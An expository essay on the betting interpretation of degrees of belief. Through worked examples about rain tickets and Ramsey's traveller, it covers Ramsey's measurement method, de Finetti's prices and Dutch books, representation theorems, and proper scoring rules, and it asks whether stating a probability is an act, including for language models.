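# Betting interpretations of degrees of belief and whether stating a belief is an act

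## The question: holding a degree of belief, stating it and choosing

A credence, or degree of belief, is how confident someone is that a proposition is true, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). According to the betting interpretation, this number is the price, as a share of the prize, at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the proposition. The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 measured belief through preferences between options, and to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1930s defined a person's probability by the rate at which the person would exchange an uncertain sum for a sure one. Since buying and selling are actions, the interpretation seems to define every probability in terms of action.

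Suppose Anna is 70 per cent confident that it will rain at noon tomorrow. Her brother asks about the weather and she tells him, "There's a 70 per cent chance of rain." She then buys a ticket for 60 pence that pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The belief, the statement and the purchase could each occur without the others. Anna could go to bed without telling anyone or buying a ticket, and still be 70 per cent confident while she sleeps. She could say "70 per cent" while thinking 40, because she wants her brother to stay at home. She could buy the ticket to please the seller, with no view about the weather.

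### The state of mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three things that "probability" can refer to: a person's confidence, the support that a body of evidence lends to a hypothesis, and physical probabilities such as the chance that a radium atom decays. Anna's 70 per cent is her degree of confidence, and her brother may look at the same sky and be only 50 per cent confident.

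There is less agreement about what sort of thing the number describes. Elliott reports in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024) that some writers think of a degree of belief as an explicit judgement made on the spot, or as the intensity of a feeling of confidence. Elliott prefers to treat it as an implicit attitude, which can influence someone's thinking without the person being aware of it. The difference matters for any talk of acts, because judging happens at a particular time and can be something a person does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts reasoning and mental arithmetic as mental actions. If Anna studies a pressure chart and works out an estimate, she has done something. The confidence she still has while she cooks dinner and thinks about other things does not seem to be a further thing she is doing.

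The number 0.7 is also not built into a state of mind, and a scale from 0 to 100 would serve as well. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, compares credence with mass. A lump of iron has no numbers written inside it, but heavier things push down the pan of a balance, so physicists can choose one lump as the standard kilogram and count how many copies of it balance a given object. The betting interpretation uses bets to measure credence as physicists use a balance to measure mass. The textbook also gives a reason to base the scale on behaviour. If credence were only the strength of an inner feeling, it would be hard to see why it should guide anyone's choices or respond to evidence.

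### The price of a ticket

A bet on a proposition has a price, which the buyer pays, and a stake, which is the prize if the proposition is true. Anna's ticket has a stake of £1. To find what it is worth to her, multiply each possible payoff by her credence that she will get it and add the results:

0.7 × £1 + 0.3 × £0 = £0.70

This is the expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by her credences. She does not expect to receive this amount, since the ticket pays either a pound or nothing. Her expected gain is the expected payoff minus the price.

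| Option | If it rains (0.7) | If it stays dry (0.3) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at 60p | +40p | −60p | +10p |
| Buy at 80p | +20p | −80p | −10p |
| Sell at 80p | −20p | +80p | +10p |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Anna cares only about money, she should buy the ticket at any price below 70 pence and sell it at any price above that. At exactly 70 pence she has no reason to prefer either side. Selling the ticket amounts to betting against rain. If she sells it for 70 pence, she loses 30 pence if it rains and gains 70 pence if it stays dry, just as she would by paying 30 pence for a £1 ticket on dry weather.

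In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) define a person's betting rate as the price divided by the stake in a bet that the person would take from either side, provided that this ratio stays the same for different stakes. Anna's rate is 0.7 whether the ticket pays £1 and costs 70 pence or pays £10 and costs £7. The calculation above derived her price from her credence, whereas the betting interpretation starts from the price at which she is indifferent and takes that price, as a share of the stake, to be her credence.

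In *Subjective Probability* (2004), Jeffrey imagines a ticket worth ten dollars if there was once life on Mars. Someone who thinks one dollar is exactly the right price for it has a probability of 0.1 for past life on Mars. A right price of one cent for a similar ticket on intelligent life would mean a probability of 0.001. Jeffrey concedes that a person may have no exact probability for such things, and that a winning ticket might be impossible to cash within the holder's lifetime. The price in this example is what someone thinks a ticket would be worth, so the ticket need not exist and no sale takes place.

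Money is also a poor unit for the purpose. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli pointed out that the same sum matters more to a pauper than to a rich man, and proposed that the value of money grows with its logarithm. Suppose that this holds for Anna and that she has exactly £1 in the world. Buying the ticket at 60 pence would leave her with £1.40 if it rains and 40 pence if it does not. The natural logarithms of 1.4 and 0.4 are about 0.34 and −0.92, so the value of buying is

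0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × (−0.92) ≈ −0.04

Keeping her pound has a value of log 1, which is 0. Anna should therefore refuse the ticket, although she is 70 per cent confident of rain and buying it has an expected gain of 10 pence. The most she should pay is about 57 pence, and anyone who took that price as her credence would put it at 0.57.

Decision theorists deal with this by replacing money with utility, a number for how much someone values an outcome. Most of them now treat utility as a measure of preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, and the preferences need not be selfish. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of the credence in each state times the utility of what the option would bring about in that state:

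EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

Here A is the option, S₁ to Sₙ are the states, O₁ to Oₙ are A's outcomes in those states, Cr is credence and U is utility. According to the standard theory, one should choose an option with the highest expected utility. On a more careful version of the betting interpretation, Anna's credence in rain is 0.7 if 0.7 units of utility is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if it rains.

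If stakes are measured in utility instead of money, ordinary decisions can count as bets. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Anna's credence in rain is 0.7, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. She takes it, and so stakes the convenience of free hands on rain. Ramsey thought of every decision as a bet in this sense.

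### Three senses of "act"

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines acts in decision theory as the options someone has to choose between, and adds that "possible act" would be a better name, since most of them never happen. Buying Anna's ticket is an act in this sense, and so is leaving it. Such an act is a choice, so there must be alternatives, and which one she takes depends partly on her credences and her preferences between their outcomes.

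Philosophers of language use the word "act" for something done in saying something, such as promising, warning or asserting. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, gave "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" as an example. Someone who says this to a willing taker is making a bet, not describing one. Austin later extended the point to plain statements, concluding that "stating is performing an act". Such a speech act takes more than the right words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a man testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining", and it happens to be raining outside. What he says is true, but he has asserted nothing. Had he asserted it, he would have presented himself as believing it.

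In a much looser usage, anything that has effects acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that agency in this broad sense is nearly everywhere, because things constantly bring about changes in one another. In this sense, a barometer needle that swings towards "rain" acts on the eye of whoever reads it. Most philosophers reserve "action" for what someone does intentionally or for a reason, which excludes a muscle spasm that lifts an arm. "Output" or "behaviour" is a safer name for what the needle and the spasm do. The boundary is not sharp, though. A cat pouncing on a mouse behaves purposefully, and many cognitive scientists would call that action without attributing reasons to the cat.

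One of these senses can apply to something Anna does when another does not. If she mutters "seventy per cent" in her sleep, her muttering is behaviour but neither a choice nor a speech act. If she silently puts a coin into a betting machine, she chooses, and in Austin's view she bets, but she states nothing.

When she answers her brother, "stating a belief is an act" is true in the speech-act sense, because she asserts something and he can hold her to it. Whether it is true in the sense of choice depends on how she came to give her answer. If she considered saying 90 per cent so that he would take a coat, and decided against it, then she chose her number from several options with the consequences in mind. If she simply told him what she thought, she may still have spoken intentionally, because he wanted to know, but her preferences affected only whether she answered. The number 70 came from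 her opinion of the weather, and she did not choose it over 60 or 80 for the sake of the results, so the claim is false in the sense of choice. Even if she did choose which number to state, it does not follow that she chose how confident to be.

### What a language model puts out

The same words are more ambiguous when applied to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because one model can produce several things that people call probabilities or choices. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and make up the next-token distribution.

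A separate step picks one token from the distribution, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after adjusting them to make the likelier tokens more or less dominant. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, so producing a sentence takes many rounds.

Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain tomorrow and requests a one-word answer. The model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.7, "No" 0.25 and everything else 0.05. The 0.7 is the probability that the next token is "Yes". It may also reflect something like confidence in rain, but the model could give "Yes" a high probability merely because that word often follows questions of this kind.

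Now suppose the person asks for a percentage instead, and the model writes "There is a 70 per cent chance of rain." This is a stated probability of rain. When the model reached the figure, the next-token distribution might have given "70" a probability of 0.4, "60" a probability of 0.3 and other tokens the remaining 0.3. The 70 per cent and the 0.4 do not contradict each other, because one is the probability of rain and the other is the probability that the next token is "70".

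Whether a next-token distribution is a set of credences is a question about something like a state of mind. For a sampled token, the question is whether anything chose it based on preferences or a random draw merely produced it. For a stated probability, the questions are whether the sentence expresses a belief and whether anyone is asserting it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

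### The claim that a probability report is an act by construction

Readers of Ramsey and de Finetti sometimes conclude quickly from the betting interpretation that reporting a probability is an act. They reason that a credence is a betting rate, and that a betting rate is a matter of which bets someone chooses, so to report a probability is to report a choice or even to make one. The report then counts as an act whatever else is true of the speaker. If this reasoning is sound for people, it may seem to extend to language models, making their output probabilities choices too.

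How much the argument proves depends on which betting interpretation it starts from. Rabinowicz and Eriksson distinguish two versions. On the first, someone's actual bets fix their credences. On the second, which Rabinowicz and Eriksson find more plausible, credences are fixed by dispositions to bet, meaning how someone would bet in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Anna has no credence in rain until she trades on the first version, but on the second she has one all along, provided that there is a price at which she would take either side. Rabinowicz and Eriksson add that someone can equate degrees of belief with betting rates without equating the beliefs themselves with dispositions to bet, since the dispositions may just depend on the beliefs.

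A weaker position holds that betting rates measure credences but are distinct from them. According to one account, De Finetti wavered between using betting rates to define credences and using them to measure credences. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach moved further from actual betting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, by identifying a degree of belief with the price someone regards as fair for a bet, whether or not the person ever enters it. At the other extreme are arrangements in which the speaker receives a payment or penalty that depends on the number stated, so stating the number is itself the transaction.

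The word "act" also needs a definition. If it means a speech act, the conclusion that stating a belief is an act doesn't depend on betting, since Austin reached it for statements of every kind. If it means any behaviour, the conclusion applies even to a barometer, which also produces readings. The betting interpretation would be important here only if "act" means a choice. The claim would then be that anyone who gives a probability has selected an option in light of their preferences, simply because of what a probability is.

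## Ramsey's traveller at a crossroads: belief as readiness to act

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, treated probability theory as a logic of partial belief, a set of rules for staying consistent when one is uncertain. Such a rule might require someone to believe a proposition to two thirds of certainty, which would be meaningless if nobody could explain what a belief of that strength was, so Ramsey looked for a way to measure belief. He compared the degree of a belief to the time between two events. The ordinary ways of measuring a time interval do not quite agree, though physicists before Einstein supposed they would, so the interval is exact only once someone specifies how to measure it. Ramsey thought the same was true of degrees of belief.

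### Feelings and effects

Ramsey rejected the idea that the degree of a belief is the intensity of a feeling of conviction. He found it inconvenient, because it is hard to put numbers on feelings, and also plainly false. People feel almost nothing about what they believe most firmly, because they take it for granted. Anna is surer that her kitchen has a floor than that it will rain tomorrow, but she feels nothing about the floor.

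Even a good instrument for measuring feelings would give the wrong scale. Ramsey argued that the only natural unit for a sensation is the smallest difference a person can notice. There is no reason to think that the step from one third to one half contains as many noticeable differences as the step from two thirds to five sixths, although the two steps are equal in probability. A belief of degree one third does have a clear connection with betting, however, because someone who holds it would accept odds of 2 to 1, risking £1 to win £2, but no worse.

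Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Bertrand Russell had already objected to defining belief through action, because people believe many things in the course of a train of thought without acting on them. Ramsey answered that a lump of arsenic is poisonous even if it never kills anyone, because it would kill anyone who ate it. Likewise, a belief may never lead to action, but it would in suitable circumstances. He rarely thought about the earth being round, but his belief that it was would guide him whenever it was relevant.

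On this account, having a degree of belief is a disposition, like being poisonous. Arsenic in a locked cupboard is poisonous without doing anything. If it kills someone, the death reveals a property that the arsenic already had. Ramsey's link between belief and action therefore does not support the idea that having a belief is itself an act.

Russell's second objection, which Ramsey took more seriously, was that beliefs cannot differ from other ideas only in their effects, because things that are otherwise identical have identical effects. Ramsey agreed, but thought that one could measure the effects while knowing little about the cause. Early experimenters, for example, found that a wire connecting zinc and copper plates in acid deflected a nearby magnetic needle. They called the current larger or smaller according to the deflection, although they could only guess what a current was.

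Interpreters disagree about whether Ramsey meant to define credences by the procedure that measures them. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, sees sympathy for that approach in the essay, but thinks it more charitable to read Ramsey as an early functionalist, who identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, denies that Ramsey was offering an operational definition, because Ramsey saw that nobody can design a measurement without a fairly rich idea of what they are measuring. The comparison with electricity favours Bradley, since the swing of a needle is evidence of a current and not what the current consists in.

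### The longest detour worth making

Ramsey imagines standing at a crossroads without knowing the way, though he rather thinks one of the two roads is right. He takes that road, looking out for someone to ask, and sees a person half a mile away across the fields. Whether he walks over depends on how inconvenient the walk is, how bad it would be to continue on the wrong road, and how confident he is that his road is right. The more confident he is, the shorter the distance he will walk to check. Ramsey proposes to measure the traveller's confidence by how far he would be willing to walk to ask.

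Let r be the value to the traveller of arriving at the right destination, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(x) the cost of walking x yards to ask. Let p be his degree of belief that he is on the right road. Ramsey supposes that the traveller faces the same situation n times and is on the right road in np of them. If he never asks, he gets r on np occasions and w on the rest, which comes to

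npr + n(1 − p)w = nw + np(r − w)

If he always asks, he always reaches the right destination, assuming that the person in the field knows the way, but he pays for the walk each time:

nr − nf(x)

Comparing the two totals shows that asking is better whenever

f(x) < (r − w)(1 − p)

The right-hand side is what the traveller expects to lose by not asking, namely the difference in value between the two destinations multiplied by his credence that he is going wrong. At the longest distance he would be willing to walk, d, the cost and the expected loss are equal. Rearranging gives Ramsey's formula:

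p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w)

Suppose the right destination is worth 10 to the traveller, the wrong one is worth 2, and the longest walk he would make to ask the way reduces the value of his journey by 2. Then his degree of belief that he is on the right road is p = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Going on without asking is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so he has no reason to prefer either. If the walk reduced the value by only 1, asking would be worth 9 and he would ask. If it reduced the value by 3, he would carry on. If he thought the two roads equally likely to be right, he would accept any reduction up to 4, and if he were certain of his road, he would never leave it to ask.

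In this story, the traveller never states his confidence, and he makes at most one choice, which is not enough to reveal the number. If he walks over to ask when the walk has a disutility of 1.5, his credence is no higher than about 0.81. If he declines a walk with a disutility of 3, it is at least 0.625. The figure of 0.75 comes from the point at which he would switch from asking to going on. That point depends on what he would do across a range of possible walks, most of which he will never have the chance to make. If the fields are empty, he has nobody to ask and no decision to make, but he is just as confident as before.

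Using the formula also requires knowing the traveller's values. If ending up in the wrong place were a disaster, with w at −10, the same limit of 2 would mean a credence of 0.9. An observer who knew only how far the traveller would walk could not tell whether he was doubtful with little to lose or confident with a lot at stake.

### Why Ramsey did not settle for money bets

The established way to measure someone's belief was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds they would accept. Ramsey called this method "fundamentally sound", since those odds reflect the person's credence, as Anna's price for her ticket did. The crossroads works on the same principle, although the traveller spends effort rather than money and nobody has to offer a bet.

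Ramsey nevertheless thought that money bets were too narrow and necessarily inexact as a way to measure belief. One source of error is the diminishing value of money, which lowered Anna's top price from 70 pence to 57. Smaller stakes reduce this error, but people may not bother with them. Some people enjoy the excitement of a bet and others dislike it, and being offered a bet may change a person's opinion. Ramsey compared the difficulty to separating two forces that act together, since the bets someone will accept depend on both what they believe and what they want.

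To separate the two, he relied on the theory that people do what they think is most likely to get them what they want. In effect, this turns the rule of expected utility into a law of psychology. Ramsey admitted that psychologists had universally discarded the theory, but thought it close enough to the truth for deliberate decisions, much as Newtonian mechanics is useful though false.

### From preferences to numbers

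In the crossroads example, Ramsey assumed numbers for the values. His general method starts from preferences alone. He imagines an experimenter who has the power of the Almighty and can convince the subject of it. The experimenter offers the subject choices between whole courses of the world to learn how the subject ranks them. Some of the offers are conditional, giving one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false.

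Suppose the traveller would most like to spend the evening at the opera, then the theatre, then the cinema, then at home. This ranking doesn't show whether he prefers the opera to the theatre by a little or a lot. His choices between conditional offers can show this, but they also depend on how likely he thinks the conditions are. Ramsey avoided this problem by finding a proposition of known credence before measuring any values.

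Ramsey began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity is of no concern to the person. He used "good" and "bad" only for what someone wants or wants to avoid, so "ethically" has no moral meaning here. Rain is not neutral for Anna, who would have to carry an umbrella. A coin landing heads seems a better candidate.

The experimenter now offers the traveller a choice between two options. One gives him the opera if the coin lands heads and an evening at home if it lands tails. The other gives him the evening at home if it lands heads and the opera if it lands tails. If he prefers the opera to staying at home but doesn't mind which option he gets, then he must think heads and tails equally likely. Write a and b for the values of the opera and home, and h for his credence in heads. His indifference means that

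ha + (1 − h)b = hb + (1 − h)a

which simplifies to (2h − 1)(a − b) = 0. Since a and b differ, h must be one half. The argument works without anyone knowing how much the opera is worth to him.

Once the experimenter has identified a credence of one half, they can use it to compare differences in value. For any four outcomes A, B, C and D, Ramsey counts the gap in value between A and B as equal to the gap between C and D if the person is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". Each outcome has a weight of one half, so if their values are a, b, c and d, indifference requires a + d = b + c, or equivalently a − b = c − d.

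Bradley shows how to build a scale from such comparisons. The scale can start with the opera at 100 and home at 0. If the traveller is indifferent between the cinema for certain and a coin toss for the opera or home, the cinema is halfway between those two, at 50. If he is indifferent between the theatre for certain and a coin toss for the opera or the cinema, the theatre is at 75. Repeating the procedure adds more marks, and the experimenter can extend the scale beyond both ends.

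The last step returns to the road. The experimenter offers the traveller either the theatre for certain or a conditional option that gives him the opera if he is on the right road and home if he is not. Suppose he is indifferent. In general, if someone is indifferent between A for certain and "B if p, C if not", Ramsey defines their credence in p as

p = (a − c)/(b − c)

For the traveller this is (75 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 0.75, the same figure that the walk across the fields gave. He cares whether his road is right, but p no longer has to be neutral, as long as p is true in outcome B and false in outcome C. The choice of scale does not affect the ratio. If the experimenter had put home at 32 and the opera at 212, the theatre would be at 167, and the ratio would be 135/180 = 0.75.

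The same indifference gives his credence that the road is wrong as (75 − 100)/(0 − 100) = 0.25, so the two credences add up to 1, as the laws of probability require. Ramsey derived the other laws using more complicated options, including bets on p that hold only if q is true, which he used to define the degree of belief in p given q.

### Elliott's replacement for neutral propositions

The method needs at least one ethically neutral proposition, and there may not be any. Elliott considers the proposition that either a coin lands heads and the subject receives $100,000, or it does not land heads and the subject gets kicked in the shins. If this is true, the subject will care a lot how the coin lands. One can construct a similar case for any proposition that could be true or false, so none is neutral in combination with every other. Ramsey's definition avoids the problem by comparing worlds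 that differ only in a single elementary fact, but it depends on Wittgenstein's doctrine that the world consists of independent facts of that kind, which few philosophers now accept. Bradley is less worried, because some propositions come close to being neutral and he thinks the assumption is acceptable in such an idealised method.

Elliott's solution is to change the offers. Ramsey used the same two prizes in both options, so the description of each prize had to leave open how the coin landed. Elliott uses different prizes of equal value. Suppose that two outcomes are both worth x to someone, one in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails, and that two others are both worth y, again one with heads and one with tails. One option gives the heads outcome worth x if the coin lands heads and the tails outcome worth y if it doesn't. The other gives the heads outcome worth y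 and the tails outcome worth x. If the person is indifferent between these options and z is their credence in heads, then

xz + y(1 − z) = yz + x(1 − z)

As long as x and y differ, z must be one half. Each outcome already includes how the coin falls, so its value reflects anything that depends on the coin. The person may care a great deal about coins in some worlds, since Elliott needs only enough pairs of equally good worlds that differ over some proposition with a credence of one half. His example is a coin toss long ago and far away that nobody bet on or noticed. A world in which it had gone the other way would be just as good.

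Elliott proves that preferences meeting his conditions fix a single credence, between 0 and 1, for each proposition. These credences need not obey the laws of probability. Someone could satisfy his basic conditions and still be more confident that it will be wet and windy than that it will be wet. Elliott regards this as an advantage, because ordinary people are not perfectly consistent and a way of measuring belief should apply to them too. However, Ramsey hoped to show that anyone whose beliefs his method could measure would have credences that obey the laws of probability, and Elliott's basic theorem does not show this.

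### What the representation theorem establishes

Ramsey listed eight axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for the method to work. One requires that for any two outcomes there be another exactly halfway between them in value. Another requires that a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, also be indifferent between A and C. He claimed that the axioms allow the experimenter to assign numbers to values, but he left out the full proof, which he compared to "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

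Later writers filled in the details and proved similar results from other axioms. Results of this kind, called representation theorems, show that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. In Ramsey's version, the preferences determine a unique set of credences, while the zero and unit of the scale of value are arbitrary.

Bradley distinguishes two uses for a theorem of this kind. One is to justify expected utility theory by arguing that rational people must accept the axioms. Ramsey's theorem is weak for this purpose, because the only reason to accept some of his axioms is that they make differences in value meaningful. The other use is measurement, where the axioms specify when someone's preferences are orderly enough to yield numbers. Here Ramsey could take expected utility for granted, and he did so openly.

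Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, asked what happens if one doesn't take it for granted. The same preferences then also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through Zynda's example, in which each probability p is replaced by 9p + 1. The traveller's credence that his road is right becomes 7.75, and his credence that it is wrong becomes 3.25. To go with these numbers, a new rule for valuing options multiplies the value of each outcome by the new credence, subtracts the value of the outcome once, and adds up the results. For the option of the opera if the road is right and home if it isn't, the calculation is

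(7.75 × 100 − 100) + (3.25 × 0 − 0) = 675

This is nine times the old value of 75. The theatre for certain has a credence of 9 × 1 + 1 = 10, so its value is 10 × 75 − 75, which is also 675. The new rule multiplies the value of every option by nine, so their order stays the same and the traveller makes the same choices.

Whether this is a problem depends on what credences are. Constructivists hold that preferences are fundamental and that credences are a convenient way of describing patterns in them. On this view, neither set of numbers is better, because both describe the same preferences. Realists hold that credences are psychologically real and help to cause preferences, so they need to explain why 0.75 is a better description than 7.75. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that 0.75 need not be better, because the two numbers, each with its own rule, may be different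 notations for one state of mind, as 0° Celsius and 32° Fahrenheit are for one temperature.

That reply does not cover every alternative. The same draft describes a case in which the values of outcomes may depend on the facts. Suppose the traveller's credence in the road is only 0.5, but everything is worth one and a half times as much to him if the road is right and half as much if it is wrong. The opera option is then worth 0.5 × 150 = 75, and the theatre for certain is worth 0.5 × 112.5 + 0.5 × 37.5 = 75. He chooses as before, yet being 50 per cent confident is surely a different state of mind from being 75 per cent confident. A realist has to say that his choices do not settle which state he is in without further assumptions about how his beliefs and values combine. The choices are then evidence of his credence, interpreted using a theory, and do not constitute it. A constructivist can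 reject that conclusion, but will still identify the credence with a pattern in the traveller's preferences and not with any single choice.

Ramsey later moved away from treating expected utility as a law of psychology. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), a postscript to the essay, he interpreted subjective probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

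### What the traveller reports

Ramsey expected readers to object that people know how strongly they believe things, and can know this only by introspection. He replied that in many cases a judgement about the strength of a belief is really about "how we should act in hypothetical circumstances". Whatever makes the traveller willing to walk only a certain distance may also give him a correct opinion about how far he would walk, without any feeling of confidence.

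Suppose a companion asks the traveller how sure he is of the road and he answers, "About 75 per cent." If Ramsey is right, he is describing a disposition, much as a chemist does by writing "poison" on a jar of arsenic. His answer is a speech act, since he asserts something, but it is neither a bet nor a walk across a field. Unlike a decision to walk or stay on the road, which can be foolish but not false, his assertion would be false if he had misjudged how far he would walk to ask the way.

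He can also lie, as Anna could to her brother. If he says "95 per cent" to stop his companion from wandering off, his credence is still 0.75, because the formula derives it from r, w and f(d), and his answer changes none of them. Ramsey's essay supports the premise that a degree of belief is a readiness to choose, but not the conclusion that anyone who states one is choosing. The argument that a probability report is a choice by construction fails because that conclusion doesn't follow from the premise.

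Even measuring degrees of belief may not require a real choice or a bet. Jeffrey objected that persuading people that a coin toss could decide the weather would change the beliefs being measured. Bradley suggests instead asking people what they would prefer if such options were available, and calculating their credences from the answers. He contrasts this with observing actual choices, which would work equally well on earthworms and people, and with asking people directly for their degrees of belief, which he thinks Ramsey clearly rejected. His method still relies on introspection, but only about preferences, such as which evening the traveller would rather have.

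## De Finetti's bettor: from naming a price to paying a penalty

Ramsey could work out the traveller's credence without the traveller naming a number. In Bruno de Finetti's method, the person names one, and it helps determine how much money they win or lose. The idea that giving a probability is a choice is therefore more plausible here than in Ramsey's crossroads example.

De Finetti was a mathematician who also worked in insurance, and he thought of probability as psychological. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, used the budget of a planned factory as an example. A budget with correct arithmetic is still useless if its figures seem unlikely to the person relying on them. Anyone who could build a car in an hour for 30 lire and sell it at once for 100,000 would soon be a millionaire, but nobody would go into the car trade because of that calculation. De Finetti thought that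 people judge, reason and control their actions by what they find probable, and that mathematicians had kept this concept out of their formulas because they feared confusion. To include it, he needed a way to attach numbers to it.

### Naming a price

In *Theory of Probability* (Italian 1970, English 1974), de Finetti defined your probability for an event E as the sure gain you judge equal to a gain of one unit if E occurs. If Anna values a guaranteed 70 pence the same as a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), a work on the foundations of physics, starts instead from the price at which someone would trade such a ticket, as the betting interpretation usually does.

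Prices named in this way have to be consistent with each other. Suppose Anna's brother prices a £1 ticket on rain and a £1 ticket on dry weather at 60 pence each. Either price would be reasonable on its own, but because he is willing to buy at both, a bookmaker can sell him the two tickets for £1.20. Only one of them will pay, so he loses 20 pence whatever the weather.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
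|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought at 60p | +40p | −60p |
| Ticket on dry weather, bought at 60p | −60p | +40p |
| Both tickets | −20p | −20p |

A set of bets like this, each acceptable at the person's own prices but certain to lose money overall, is a Dutch book. If the brother had priced both tickets at 40 pence, the bookmaker would have bought them from him for 80 pence and collected £1. The brother avoids a certain loss only if his two prices add up to £1, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1. Each price must also be between nothing and £1, for a similar reason. Someone who pays £1.10 for a ticket that pays at most £1 loses whatever the weather, and so does someone who pays another person to take the ticket away. De Finetti called prices coherent if nobody can build a Dutch book from them.

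In his thesis *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, Colin Elliot (2019) separates the Dutch book theorem from the Dutch book argument. According to the theorem, betting prices are safe from a guaranteed loss if and only if they obey the basic laws of probability. The argument's conclusion is that degrees of belief must obey those laws too, which requires the further premise that degrees of belief are betting prices. Anna's brother would lose his 20 pence even if he had drawn both prices out of a hat and had no opinion about the weather, so the loss alone is no evidence of what he believes.

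De Finetti knew that money was an imperfect unit. *Extended probabilities and their application to statistical inference* (2021) quotes his admission that working with utility would make the theory "watertight". He kept money because he wanted to combine bets, and amounts of money add up in a way that utilities do not. Suppose again that Anna has £1 in the world and values money by its logarithm. Winning 50 pence is worth about 0.41 to her, and winning a second 50 pence about 0.29, because she is richer by then. The utility of a ticket therefore depends on which others she holds, whereas the amounts in pence in the table above can simply be added.

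### The trouble with a bookmaker

De Finetti's betting scheme has a safeguard like the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. Anna names a price, and the bookmaker then decides whether to buy from her or sell to her. If she names 85 pence for a ticket she thinks is worth 70, he may sell her one, and she expects to lose 15 pence. If she names 70 pence, she expects to break even whichever side he takes.

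The safeguard fails if Anna can guess which side the bookmaker will take. Suppose she knows he is 90 per cent confident of rain. He will buy at any price below 90 pence, so she can name a price of 85, sell him a ticket she values at 70, and expect to gain 15 pence. If she had named her honest price of 70, she would have expected to gain nothing.

In 1937 de Finetti called it "trivial and obvious" that bets reveal a person's probabilities. Berkovitz recounts in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that he later had doubts, because two parties to a bet are in something like a game, and a player may gain by announcing a number other than the one they believe. Colin Elliot argues that anticipating the direction of the bet often makes the betting definition wrong.

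Anna's price of 85 pence is a choice, because she considered several numbers and took the one with the best consequences for her. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to her opinion of the weather. Anyone who took the price as her credence would be wrong by 15 percentage points.

### The squared penalty

De Finetti's remedy was to remove the bookmaker. Anna announces a number r and, once the weather is known, pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry. The penalty is the squared distance between r and the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The meteorological statistician Glenn Brier had published a similar rule for scoring weather forecasts in 1950. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes this kind of arrangement as a game between a decision-maker and Nature. The weather does not depend on the number Anna announces, whereas a bookmaker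 can see her number before choosing a side of the bet.

Let p be Anna's credence in rain. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Multiplying out gives p − 2pr + r², which can be rearranged as

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever she announces. The term (r − p)² is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so her expected penalty is lowest when she announces exactly what she believes. For a credence of 0.7, the values are as follows.

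| Number announced (r) | Expected penalty when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

A rule for rewarding or penalising stated probabilities is proper if people expect to do at least as well by stating the credence they hold as by stating any other number, and strictly proper if they expect to do worse with any other number. The squared penalty is strictly proper, and so is a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happens.

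Other penalties that look just as fair are not proper. If Anna's penalty were the plain distance between r and the truth, its expected value would be 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r. Announcing an honest 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42, while announcing 1 would give only 0.30, so she would do best to claim to be certain. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) uses a similar example, in which misreporting a belief lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Squaring works because it penalizes large errors disproportionately, so Anna would no longer do best by ignoring the 30 per cent chance of dry weather.

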